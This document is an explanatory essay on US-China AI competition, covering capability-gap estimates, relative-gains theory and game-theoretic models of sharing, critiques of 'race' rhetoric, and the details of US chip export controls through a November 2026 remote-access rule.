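Estimates of the American lead over China show the same disagreement. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own tests it was about eight months behind.

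CAISI combined the tests using a method from the design of school exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the difference between them determines the chance of success. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored an estimated 460 points above DeepSeek V4. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high. It would solve a task more than nine times in ten if DeepSeek V4 solved it half the time.

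The individual scores show how a lead of this size could go unnoticed:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (contest mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

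Both models scored close to perfect on the first two tests, which left little room for a difference. The gap was widest on harder tasks, including PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions were not public. CAISI works for one of the two competitors, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap was 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. By these estimates, Chinese developers seem to be catching up, but the percentages need careful interpretation because a 3 percent difference can be trivial on one test and the result of months of work on another.

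The latest figures also do not show whether the gap in months has shrunk. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in December, compared with eight months for DeepSeek V4 in the spring. But DeepSeek V4's lag was either two months or eight, depending on the tests used, so different tests could explain much of the apparent progress. A joint British and American evaluation in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), still found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the latest leading models in cyber tests. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility that the gap is as long as nine months.

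Most of these estimates are short, between three and nine months, but the United States has led for years. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

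A lead in a particular model is therefore brief, but a country can stay ahead for a long time by producing new ones. Refusing a rival access to the latest model mostly withholds something the rival will have within a year. The refusal has a longer effect only if access would also help the rival build its next model. It might, because developers can train their own model on another model's answers, a technique known as distillation. Chips and experienced researchers would more obviously help, since they contribute to every later model.

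### What could a country do with a short lead?

A lead of a few months could still matter if a country could turn it into a lasting advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues take this possibility seriously because they expect AI to change the basis of economic power by letting a country replace labor with chips. They also think superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, might speed up every kind of military research.

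They distinguish two levels of military advantage. At the lower level, a state could overpower its rivals without making their nuclear weapons useless, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure. At the higher level, which they call a "strategic monopoly", it could locate every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher or shoot down every missile fired in return, leaving its rivals at its mercy. In the formula, both the yearly loss *h* and the duration *t* could then be enormous, and even a small chance of this outcome might justify withholding chips and models from a rival.

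Turning a temporary lead in AI into a lasting advantage depends on the leader acting before its rivals catch up. If they are three months behind, the leader has three months to develop a decisive weapon, produce enough of it, and use it or threaten to. A cyberweapon might be ready in time, but a missile shield needs factories, launch sites and tests, so a rival would probably have equally good AI long before the shield worked. The case for a lasting advantage is stronger if the lead grows because better AI speeds up research on the next generation. But the measured gaps do not show that happening so far, at least among publicly available models.

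*Superintelligence Strategy* also gives a leading country a reason for restraint. A rival that fears a strategic monopoly may sabotage the project by hacking the training run or attacking the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and consider it a possible basis for stability, like nuclear deterrence. A country that withholds everything could therefore make its rivals more likely to attack. One measure they propose is more transparency about data centers. They argue for keeping chips away mainly from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which the United States and China both have an interest in stopping. The restraint they recommend toward rivals is limited, because they still want the West to stay at the forefront.

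*Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a paper from the American research organization RAND, argues that the United States should prepare for a marathon of diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy (called adoption in this reference). It describes national security officials as seeing the competition with China instead as a sprint toward a "clear finish line", the first artificial general intelligence. If the paper is right, no single invention will end the race, and a country's advantage will depend on how widely and how well it uses AI.

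Suppose one country has a new model today and another gets an equally good one three months later. The first country takes ten years to bring the model into half of its companies, and the second takes seven. The second country then reaches that point two years and nine months before the first. This kind of advantage depends on trained workers, reliable electricity and managers who have reorganized their businesses. It could last because these take a long time to develop, rather than because of secrecy.

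Supporters of this view do not agree on who is ahead. Ding (2023) told the US Senate in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that China was far from being a scientific and technological superpower when judged by its capacity to spread inventions rather than to invent. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment, with AI in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. China may have improved between 2023 and 2026, or the two assessments may cover different things. Either way, a government that wants to protect a lead in adoption may not know whether it has one.

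Both ideas of the prize can also be partly right. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats the competition as both a sprint to develop the best systems and a marathon to accumulate benefits, minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. In the marathon, a country could gain on its rivals by having fewer accidents, and withholding technology from them would not help it do that.

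The two views have nearly opposite implications for what a leader should withhold. If the race is a sprint, a leader should guard its latest models and the chips needed to train their successors, and advice on a national AI strategy hardly matters. If the race is about adoption, a model that is six months old may be good enough for most offices and factories, and anyone can download one. Chips would still matter, because a country needs many of them to run AI across its economy. But advice would matter more than in a sprint, especially from people who have already introduced AI into hospitals, tax offices or power companies. A leader that wanted to slow a rival's adoption would have to worry about consultants and visiting officials as well as chips, though Ghana's experience suggests that good advice is far from enough for adoption.

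## When does another country's gain count as a loss?

A country that leads in AI has a competitive reason to slow a rival's adoption of it only if the rival's progress makes the leader worse off. Often this isn't obvious. If Chinese hospitals detect cancer earlier, nobody in the United States becomes sicker, and American patients may benefit from what Chinese doctors learn. But a healthier and richer China could afford a larger navy. Whether the argument's second premise holds, that another state's gain in AI is one's own loss, depends on how seriously a government should take that possibility.

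Scholars of international relations debated the general question in the 1980s and 1990s. Liberal institutionalists thought that states mainly want absolute gains, meaning gains for themselves, and that international institutions can help them cooperate. Realists thought that states also have to watch relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others. They argued that no world government protects states from one another, so today's partner may later use its gains against them.

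### How much does the gap matter?

The best-known realist statement is Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Grieco wrote that states fundamentally aim to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". A state may therefore turn down a deal that would benefit it if its partner would benefit more. He expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the helper gains from a deal and W is what the recipient gains. U is the deal's value to the helper after it accounts for the gap between those gains, and k is how sensitive the helper is to that gap. A state with a k of zero cares only about its own gain.

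Suppose a sale of chips gains the leader 2 and the laggard 5. The laggard gains 3 more, so the sale's value to the leader is 2 − 3k, where k is the weight the leader puts on that gap. Refusing has a value of 0 because neither side gains anything. The sale is worthwhile if k is below 2/3. At k = 0.8 its value is −0.4, so the leader should refuse even though it would profit from the sale.

The same formula can be written as U = (1 + k)V − kW. Each unit the recipient gains lowers the helper's U by k, so k plays roughly the same role as *h* in the argument for withholding. But even a helper with a fairly high k should accept many deals that favor the recipient. At k = 0.8, it should accept any deal in which the recipient gains less than 2.25 times as much as the helper.

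Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, considered this a flaw in the formula. In his example, one state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60. A state that refused whenever its partner gained more would reject the deal, but with k = 0.7 the formula gives the deal a positive value, 0.5, so the state should accept. Grieco had meant k to make cooperation harder. Whether or not the formula captures what he meant, it shows that a government can worry about relative gains and still have good reason to help.

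Very unequal deals are harder to justify for the country with more data. If a country with ten million hospital scans pools them with its neighbor's one million, the neighbor's error falls about 35 times as much as the larger country's, according to the formula for language models used earlier. If a given reduction in error is worth the same to both countries, the country with more scans should agree only if its k is below about 0.03.

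A state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, k, probably differs from one recipient to another. Grieco thought it was above zero even between allies. Lieshout argued that states are less sensitive to gaps when their capabilities are very different, which would help explain why Germany could support Ghana's strategy without worrying about who gained more. He also pointed out that utilities are postulated and have no empirical content of their own. The same is true of k, so anyone can explain a refusal afterward by saying that k must have been high. The formula is useful only if we have some other way to determine how high k should be.

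### Adding a third state

Lieshout also argued that a state should compare a deal with what will happen if it refuses, which Grieco left out. A state facing destruction by a common enemy should join an alliance even if its ally gets far more out of it. In the chip example, refusing has a value of zero only if the laggard then gets no chips and nobody else benefits.

Other states can change both sides of the comparison. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. To see why, suppose that the leader also measures itself against a third state, with a k of 1, while its k toward the laggard stays at 0.8. If X is the third state's gain, the formula becomes:

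U = V − 0.8(W − V) − 1(X − V)

| Leader's choice | Leader gains | Laggard gains | Third state gains | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and nobody else helps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Refuse, and the third state helps instead | 0 | 5 | 2 | −6 |

Helping still shrinks the leader's lead over the laggard, but it now also puts the leader 2 ahead of the third state, which raises the value of the deal from −0.4 to 1.6. The deal is worth the same if the leader is no more competitive overall and divides its original 0.8 equally between the two states, giving each a k of 0.4. If it divided the 0.8 among ten states, the deal would be worth 3.2, because the laggard would be only one competitor among many.

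Realists did not accept that this settled the matter. In a published debate (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal replied with a new proof that did not rely on the disputed assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns*, argued that existing work on larger numbers of states still depended on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions.

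For AI, a simpler problem is that a government may not care equally about all other states. If the leader's k toward the third state were 0.01 instead of 1, helping would have a value of −0.38, hardly better than in the two-state case. Snidal allowed that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central. In frontier model development, the United States and China are far more central than anyone else. His argument should therefore weaken the case for withholding help from most countries more than the case for the United States and China withholding it from each other.

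In the last row of the table, another state would provide the same help if the leader refused. The laggard gets its 5 either way, and the leader can only choose whether it or the other state earns the 2. Helping is then better for the leader at every value of k, however hostile the two states are, so the argument for withholding needs its fourth premise, that refusal keeps the capability from the recipient.

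### Can the recipient turn its gain into force?

Grieco's formula treats k as a feature of a state's preferences. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) instead links concern for relative gains to the constraints states face. In his model, states want only to get as much as possible for themselves. They worry about a partner's larger gain if it would let the partner benefit from attacking them. When war would leave an attacker worse off, the same states can accept unequal gains.

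An example much simpler than Powell's model shows how this could work. The deal again gives the leader 2 and the laggard 5, and the leader does not mind the gap itself. But the laggard's extra strength creates some chance of a later attack, in which the leader would lose 20.

| Chance of an attack made possible by the deal | Expected loss | Value of the deal to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 |
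| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 4 | −2 |

The leader wants the same thing in all three rows, but it refuses in the last one because its circumstances are more dangerous. An observer who saw only the refusal might conclude that the leader was obsessed with relative gains.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, credits Powell with showing that the older debate had mistaken an effect, concern for relative gains, for a cause. That debate was partly about which preferences to assume, a question that evidence about behavior could not settle. If concern for relative gains is an effect, researchers can ask what produces it. The post mentions two possible causes from Powell's later work. One is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, and the other is whether attack or defense has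 the advantage.

As long as the United States and China can each retaliate with nuclear weapons, an attack would be disastrous for the attacker, and a modest gain in AI should not make one attractive. Most gains from AI would therefore matter little to the other side's survival. The exception is a gain that removes the other side's ability to retaliate, the "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

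Grieco called Powell's approach constructive but thought it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Bargaining power is plausibly one of them. A country whose companies and agencies rely on another's AI may have to make concessions in trade talks even if neither side ever considers war, and nuclear deterrence does little to prevent this.

### Gains to allies

A rival can use its strength against a country that helps it, while an ally may use its strength against that country's enemies. *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (Gowa, 1994) develops this idea for trade. Trade lets a country use its resources more efficiently, which frees some of them for its armed forces. Trading with an adversary therefore harms a country's security even though it brings economic benefits, while trading with an ally improves its security.

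Grieco's formula does not include such a benefit, but it is easy to add a term that counts an ally's gain in favor of helping. If we leave out the gap and assume that each unit an ally gains improves the helper's security by 0.2, a deal that brings the helper 2 and the ally 5 is worth 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3. Even giving up 0.5 would be worthwhile for the helper if it raised the ally's capability by 5, since the security benefit would be 1.

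If Gowa is right, allies should trade more with one another, but *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long, 2003) reports that earlier studies of this question had inconsistent results. Governments also misjudge who will still be an ally in ten years, and chips or trained engineers will outlast some alliances. Gowa's argument supports helping an ally most clearly when both countries expect to face the same enemy for as long as the help remains useful.

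### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The discussion so far has covered only one state's decision whether to share. When two states both have something to share, each must also guess what the other will do. Game theorists model this with payoff tables, and two of their standard games lead to very different advice.

Imagine that states A and B each decide whether to share their AI research results. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Here is a prisoner's dilemma:

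| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Country A should withhold whether or not it expects country B to share. If B shares, A gets 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 1 by withholding and nothing by sharing. B should reason the same way, so they end up with 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had shared.

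The second game is a stag hunt. It is named after a parable in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A withholds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change in payoffs is that a state now gets 2 instead of 5 when it receives the other's results and withholds its own. A now does best to share if B shares, and still does best to withhold if B withholds. Mutual sharing and mutual withholding are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

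A state in a prisoner's dilemma must believe that it would be better off if it alone had both sets of results than if both states had them. This is plausible for a new way of breaking into computer networks, which is worth more when the other side cannot use it or defend against it. A state in a stag hunt must believe that it would be better off if both had the results. Two countries studying a disease might be in this position if each needs the other to test and improve its methods.

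Even in a stag hunt, a state should share only if it trusts the other enough. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a general rule, which it applies to companies deciding how much to invest in safety. An actor should cooperate if its expected payoff is higher from cooperating than from not cooperating, given the chance that the other will cooperate too. If *p* is the chance that B shares, A can expect 3*p* from sharing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from withholding. Sharing is better when *p* is above one half, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma withholding is better whatever the value of *p*.

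Concern for relative gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In Grieco's formula, k is the weight a state gives to the gap between its own gain and its rival's. If A withholds while B shares, A gets 2 and leads by 2, so it values the outcome at 2 + 2k. If both share, there is no gap, and A values the outcome at 3. When k is above 0.5, A prefers to withhold even if B is certain to share. When k is below 0.5, A prefers to share only if the probability that B will share is higher than 0.5 + k. With k at 0.3, A would need to be more than 80 percent confident that B will share.

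This fits Snidal's conclusion that, between two states, relative gains give a good reason to treat international politics as a prisoner's dilemma. He also found that relative gains matter much less when the original situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, the game remains a stag hunt only if k is fairly small, and even then cooperation requires more trust.

Repeated dealings can make sharing worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish the other later. But according to the 2024 blog post, a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, since there may be no next round. Countries that fear a strategic monopoly fear that it would give a rival this power.

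### Is it a race?

Babic and Wong think AI competition resembles a stag hunt more than a race. They describe a two-party race as a contest for a prize that only one side can enjoy, but that neither can easily keep from the other. They consider AI models nearly the reverse. Developers can exclude people, as OpenAI did with users in China. But anyone can run DeepSeek's open-weight models, and one more user does not use them up, though running them does take energy and computing power.

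The stag in their comparison represents both the commercial benefit of developing AI together and the prevention of mistakes, such as a crisis that escalates because one side overestimates the threat from the other. They would like governments to pursue both through international institutions that can settle disputes.

Their example of a race, the scene in *Rebel Without a Cause* where two teenagers drive toward a cliff and the first to swerve loses, does not fit their definition well. Game theorists call this chicken. Each driver wants the other to give way, and the worst result comes if neither does, whereas in an ordinary race someone can win without anyone going over a cliff.

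A larger problem is that being able to share a good without using it up does not determine which game countries are playing. Two armies can use the same hacking model without depleting it, yet each may strongly prefer to be the only one that has it. Their payoffs would then look like the first table, not the second. Babic and Wong's argument may therefore hold for medical research but not for cyberweapons, and a government has to deal with both.

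Chips come closer to being a good that only one side can use. When states divide a fixed good, giving one side a larger share always leaves less for the other, according to the 2024 blog post, which follows the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. If factories can make only a certain number of advanced chips this year, a chip that goes to China cannot also go to an American data center. In that narrow sense, one country's gain is the other's loss, even if they are on excellent terms. This is less true over several years, because money from chip sales can help pay for more factories.

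Babic and Wong answer the case against selling chips by pointing to cheaper electronics for American households and US leverage over countries that depend on American technology. Both benefits are part of V, the helper's own gain. Their list shows that a calculation without V is incomplete, but because they do not estimate how large the benefits are, it cannot show that a sale is worthwhile for a government with a high k.

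### Who benefits from talk of a race?

Critics of describing AI development as a race also object to how people use the idea. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes a loose group of industry and national security figures who increasingly invoke the race to resist regulation of large American technology companies. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, a chapter of *Artificial Power* (2025) by Brennan, Kak and Myers West, reports that opponents used the argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. People then used it to argue for public investment, subsidies and export controls as well.

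Some people who promoted the idea had money at stake. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, whose company sold data to AI developers, addressed a message to President Trump with the words "America Must Win the AI War" and a link to a five-point plan. Marc Andreessen, who invests in technology companies, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk was China winning global dominance.

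Companies in the industry have different interests in withholding, however. The AI Now chapter acknowledges that limits on chip exports close off a huge market for American hardware firms and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. Nvidia responded by promoting "sovereign AI", its term for a nation's ability to produce its own AI, which usually means buying Nvidia's chips. For model developers, the same limits hold back Chinese competitors. Babic and Wong note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called export controls essential. Talk of an AI race can therefore help one company avoid regulation while leading to policies that cost another company billions.

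A claim can be convenient for a company and still be true, so its accuracy needs a separate check. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* begins with a November 2017 speech in which Eric Schmidt predicted that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and surpass it by 2025. That did not happen in frontier models, where Chinese models were still months behind the best American ones in 2026. The forecast might look more accurate if judged by the use of AI in factories and ports.

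In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines how race talk supports giving up safety oversight. He calls the belief that a country must do this to win "Regulation Sacrifice." The belief makes sense only if speed brings a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation considerably, and the extra speed does more for national security than the oversight would. Abiri disputes all three. He cites evidence that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, and argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty.

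His title suggests a prisoner's dilemma in which every country deregulates because the others might, and all become less safe. But he makes a stronger argument, that deregulation fails even for a country that does it alone. If he is right, each country should keep its safety rules whatever its rivals do, and deregulating is a mistake that better information could correct rather than a dilemma. His argument concerns domestic rules, so someone who agreed with all of it could still oppose selling chips to a rival.

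### Can race talk create a race?

The stag hunt can be used to test the claim that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will share, which is enough for A to share too. After a year of speeches about defeating A, A lowers its estimate to 40 percent and withholds. B sees this and withholds as well. Each now has evidence that the other is a rival, although both would still gain more if both shared. Askell and colleagues describe a similar cycle among companies, in which one side's visible loss of trust gives the other a reason to trust less.

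In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would change nothing, since both sides would have withheld anyway. The charge is therefore persuasive only for the parts of AI where both sides would gain from an exchange. The speeches may also raise k, because a government that hears often enough that China's progress threatens it may become more sensitive to gaps that pose no danger.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports something like this in Washington. It says that many in the American AI industry and government consider cooperation with China anathema because they think so much in terms of competition. It also describes Chinese leaders as open to the idea that sharing what they have learned about governing AI may be in China's interest. This openness, like that in China's 2017 plan, may simply suit a country that is behind.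 But the American government would not find out whether the openness was genuine if it never made an offer.

### Rivals' military uses

Defenders of the race description reply that rivals use AI for military purposes whatever the competition is called. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance accused some authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence and surveillance. Responsible Statecraft critically quoted a supporter of faster adoption who warned that delay would leave Americans to face "a 21st century adversary with 20th century tools". Even Abiri accepts that AI development poses real challenges for national security.

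Vance's accusation is a politician's, but the general point does not depend on it. American companies have changed their own rules to permit military work. The AI Now chapter lists several cases:

- OpenAI amended its usage policy so that armed forces could use its tools, a change reported in January 2024.
- Meta announced in November 2024 that the US government could use its Llama models for national security.
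- Google dropped its long-standing ban on using its AI for weapons in February 2025.

AI Now presents this as companies seeking favor with the state. A Chinese official could read the same list as proof that American progress in AI will strengthen the American armed forces. On Powell's account, that official would be right to worry about relative gains, as would an American official who saw similar evidence about China, even if neither had heard any talk of a race.

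The reply is weaker as a reason to withhold all help. It shows that some AI gains can become military gains, which raises k for help that contributes to them. CSET's point that little transfers from commercial data to military systems suggests that online shopping records would not contribute, and neither would advice on consulting the public about a strategy. Technologies with many uses are harder to judge. A government can send an adviser on hospital records without helping anyone attack a power grid, but an advanced AI chip can run software for either purpose.

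## What do the United States and China withhold from each other?

Because advanced chips have many uses, the US government restricts them mainly by how powerful they are and who will use them. It has limited China's purchases since 2022, and in November 2026 it began to limit the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China restricts exports of metals that American chip, car and weapons makers need.

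Both policies rely on the argument's fourth premise, that refusing help keeps the capability from the recipient. Renting American chips abroad, smuggling them in, or buying Chinese ones instead would each lower *s*, the share of the gain that China could not get elsewhere.

### How a chip export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most American export controls on chips. Its rules usually require the exporter to apply for a license. BIS almost always refuses applications that fall under a "presumption of denial", and considers each application under "case-by-case review" on its merits.

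Whether a sale needs a license can depend on four things:

| What matters | How it works for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Performance | Chips above a threshold need a license |
| Destination | Some groups of countries face stricter rules; Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran |
| Customer | Companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, need licenses that others do not; a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company often counts as Chinese |
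| Use | The exporter needs a license if it knows that the buyer will use the chips for a restricted purpose |

BIS measures a chip's performance as total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillions of operations the chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is about 16,000.

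American controls also reach many chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a license for a chip from a Taiwanese factory if the factory used American technology to make it. This lets the United States withhold manufacturing as well as finished products. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* gives the example of two Chinese chip developers that BIS put on the Entity List, along with their subsidiaries. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a license to send these developers the chips they had designed.

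### From the first controls to the H200

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market. It had the same processing power but slower connections to other chips, which kept it within the limits. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, and the H800 then also needed a license.

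The stated aims of the controls also grew. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justified the revision as keeping China from getting technology to modernize its military. New rules in December 2024 restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run at full speed. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes their aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. This aim goes beyond preventing misuse by China's military and is much closer to the argument from advantage.

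In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies could buy with few limits.
- Most other countries would have had a national cap, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027 for ordinary purchases.
- China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have faced a presumption of denial.

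The rule would also have controlled the parameters of some closed models, but it never took effect in practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, reports that industry and American allies protested. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, he said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, provided that the exporter met several conditions:

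- Sales to China must not delay any order from an American customer or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the exporter ships to American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users in countries such as China, Russia and Iran.

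These conditions suggest that the US government worries about relative gains. American customers must have received at least two H200s for every one that China receives. The American lead would in practice be larger than two to one, because American companies can also buy Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips.

The deal also let the United States government collect a 25 percent tariff by having the chips pass through the country on their way to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) put licensed sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, or about 80,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The tariff on those sales would come to about $600 million.

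On November 17, Nvidia's interim head, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether shipments would resume. The January policy shows that the US government was willing to let China have some chips, so the halt is weak evidence that it has since decided to withhold H200s.

### How Chinese companies rented American chips

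A company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on a machine in Malaysia, for example, sending its training data there over the internet and downloading the finished model. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export. Before November 2026, American controls therefore did not stop data centers from serving customers in countries that could not import the chips, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

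Megaspeed, a Singaporean company founded in 2023, became the best-known supplier. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes it as Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Reuters reviewed internal records showing about $13.3 billion in AI computing deals in 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it overstates what Megaspeed spent on chips. A Singaporean unit of the Chinese company Alibaba appears often in the records, including in agreements for computing capacity through 2028.

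US officials also suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. China denied related spying allegations, and Megaspeed said it was investigating whether it had complied with export controls, according to AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026).

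The affair led to a political dispute in Washington. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as head of the company in November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. The Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) quotes Trump suggesting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

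The scandal probably explains the new rule's timing more than its existence. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. According to an unusual line in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which fits this account.

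### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. As an interim final rule, it applied before the public could comment. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the official term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI throughout.

Its main provision now requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center anywhere outside the United States that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. BIS will review applications case by case.

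Significant means more than 12 million TPP. At about 16,000 TPP each, this is 750 H200s. Several details make the limit harder to avoid:

- Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading the chips over linked sites.
- The owner or operator needs a license if a data center bought its chips for other customers and later starts to supply Chinese ones.
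- The control still applies when someone builds the American chips into a foreign product, however small a part of the product they are.
- Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue.

Suppose a data center in Japan has 5,000 H200s. If it has no other customers from the listed countries, it can rent 500 of the chips to a Chinese game company without a license, because 500 chips amount to 8 million TPP. Renting out 1,000 would bring the total to 16 million, which would require a license.

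The limit is low for companies that want to train the largest models, but it still allows useful work. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final version. That cluster had a TPP of about 33 million, nearly three times the limit. With 750 similar chips, the same training would take about five months. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent enough chips abroad to repeat what DeepSeek did in late 2024, but it would have trouble catching up with companies that train on tens of thousands of newer chips.

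The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media. BIS considers them less of a security threat than training advanced models. But both use the same chips, so a dishonest customer could describe a training run as product recommendations. An operator therefore has to know what its customers are running as well as who they are.

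The second part of the rule covers five countries that BIS thinks have an unusually high risk of diverting chips: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any of them, even for customers with no Chinese ties. American companies' data centers there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data center for Malaysian hospitals therefore has to wait for a license, while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. BIS can add more countries, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

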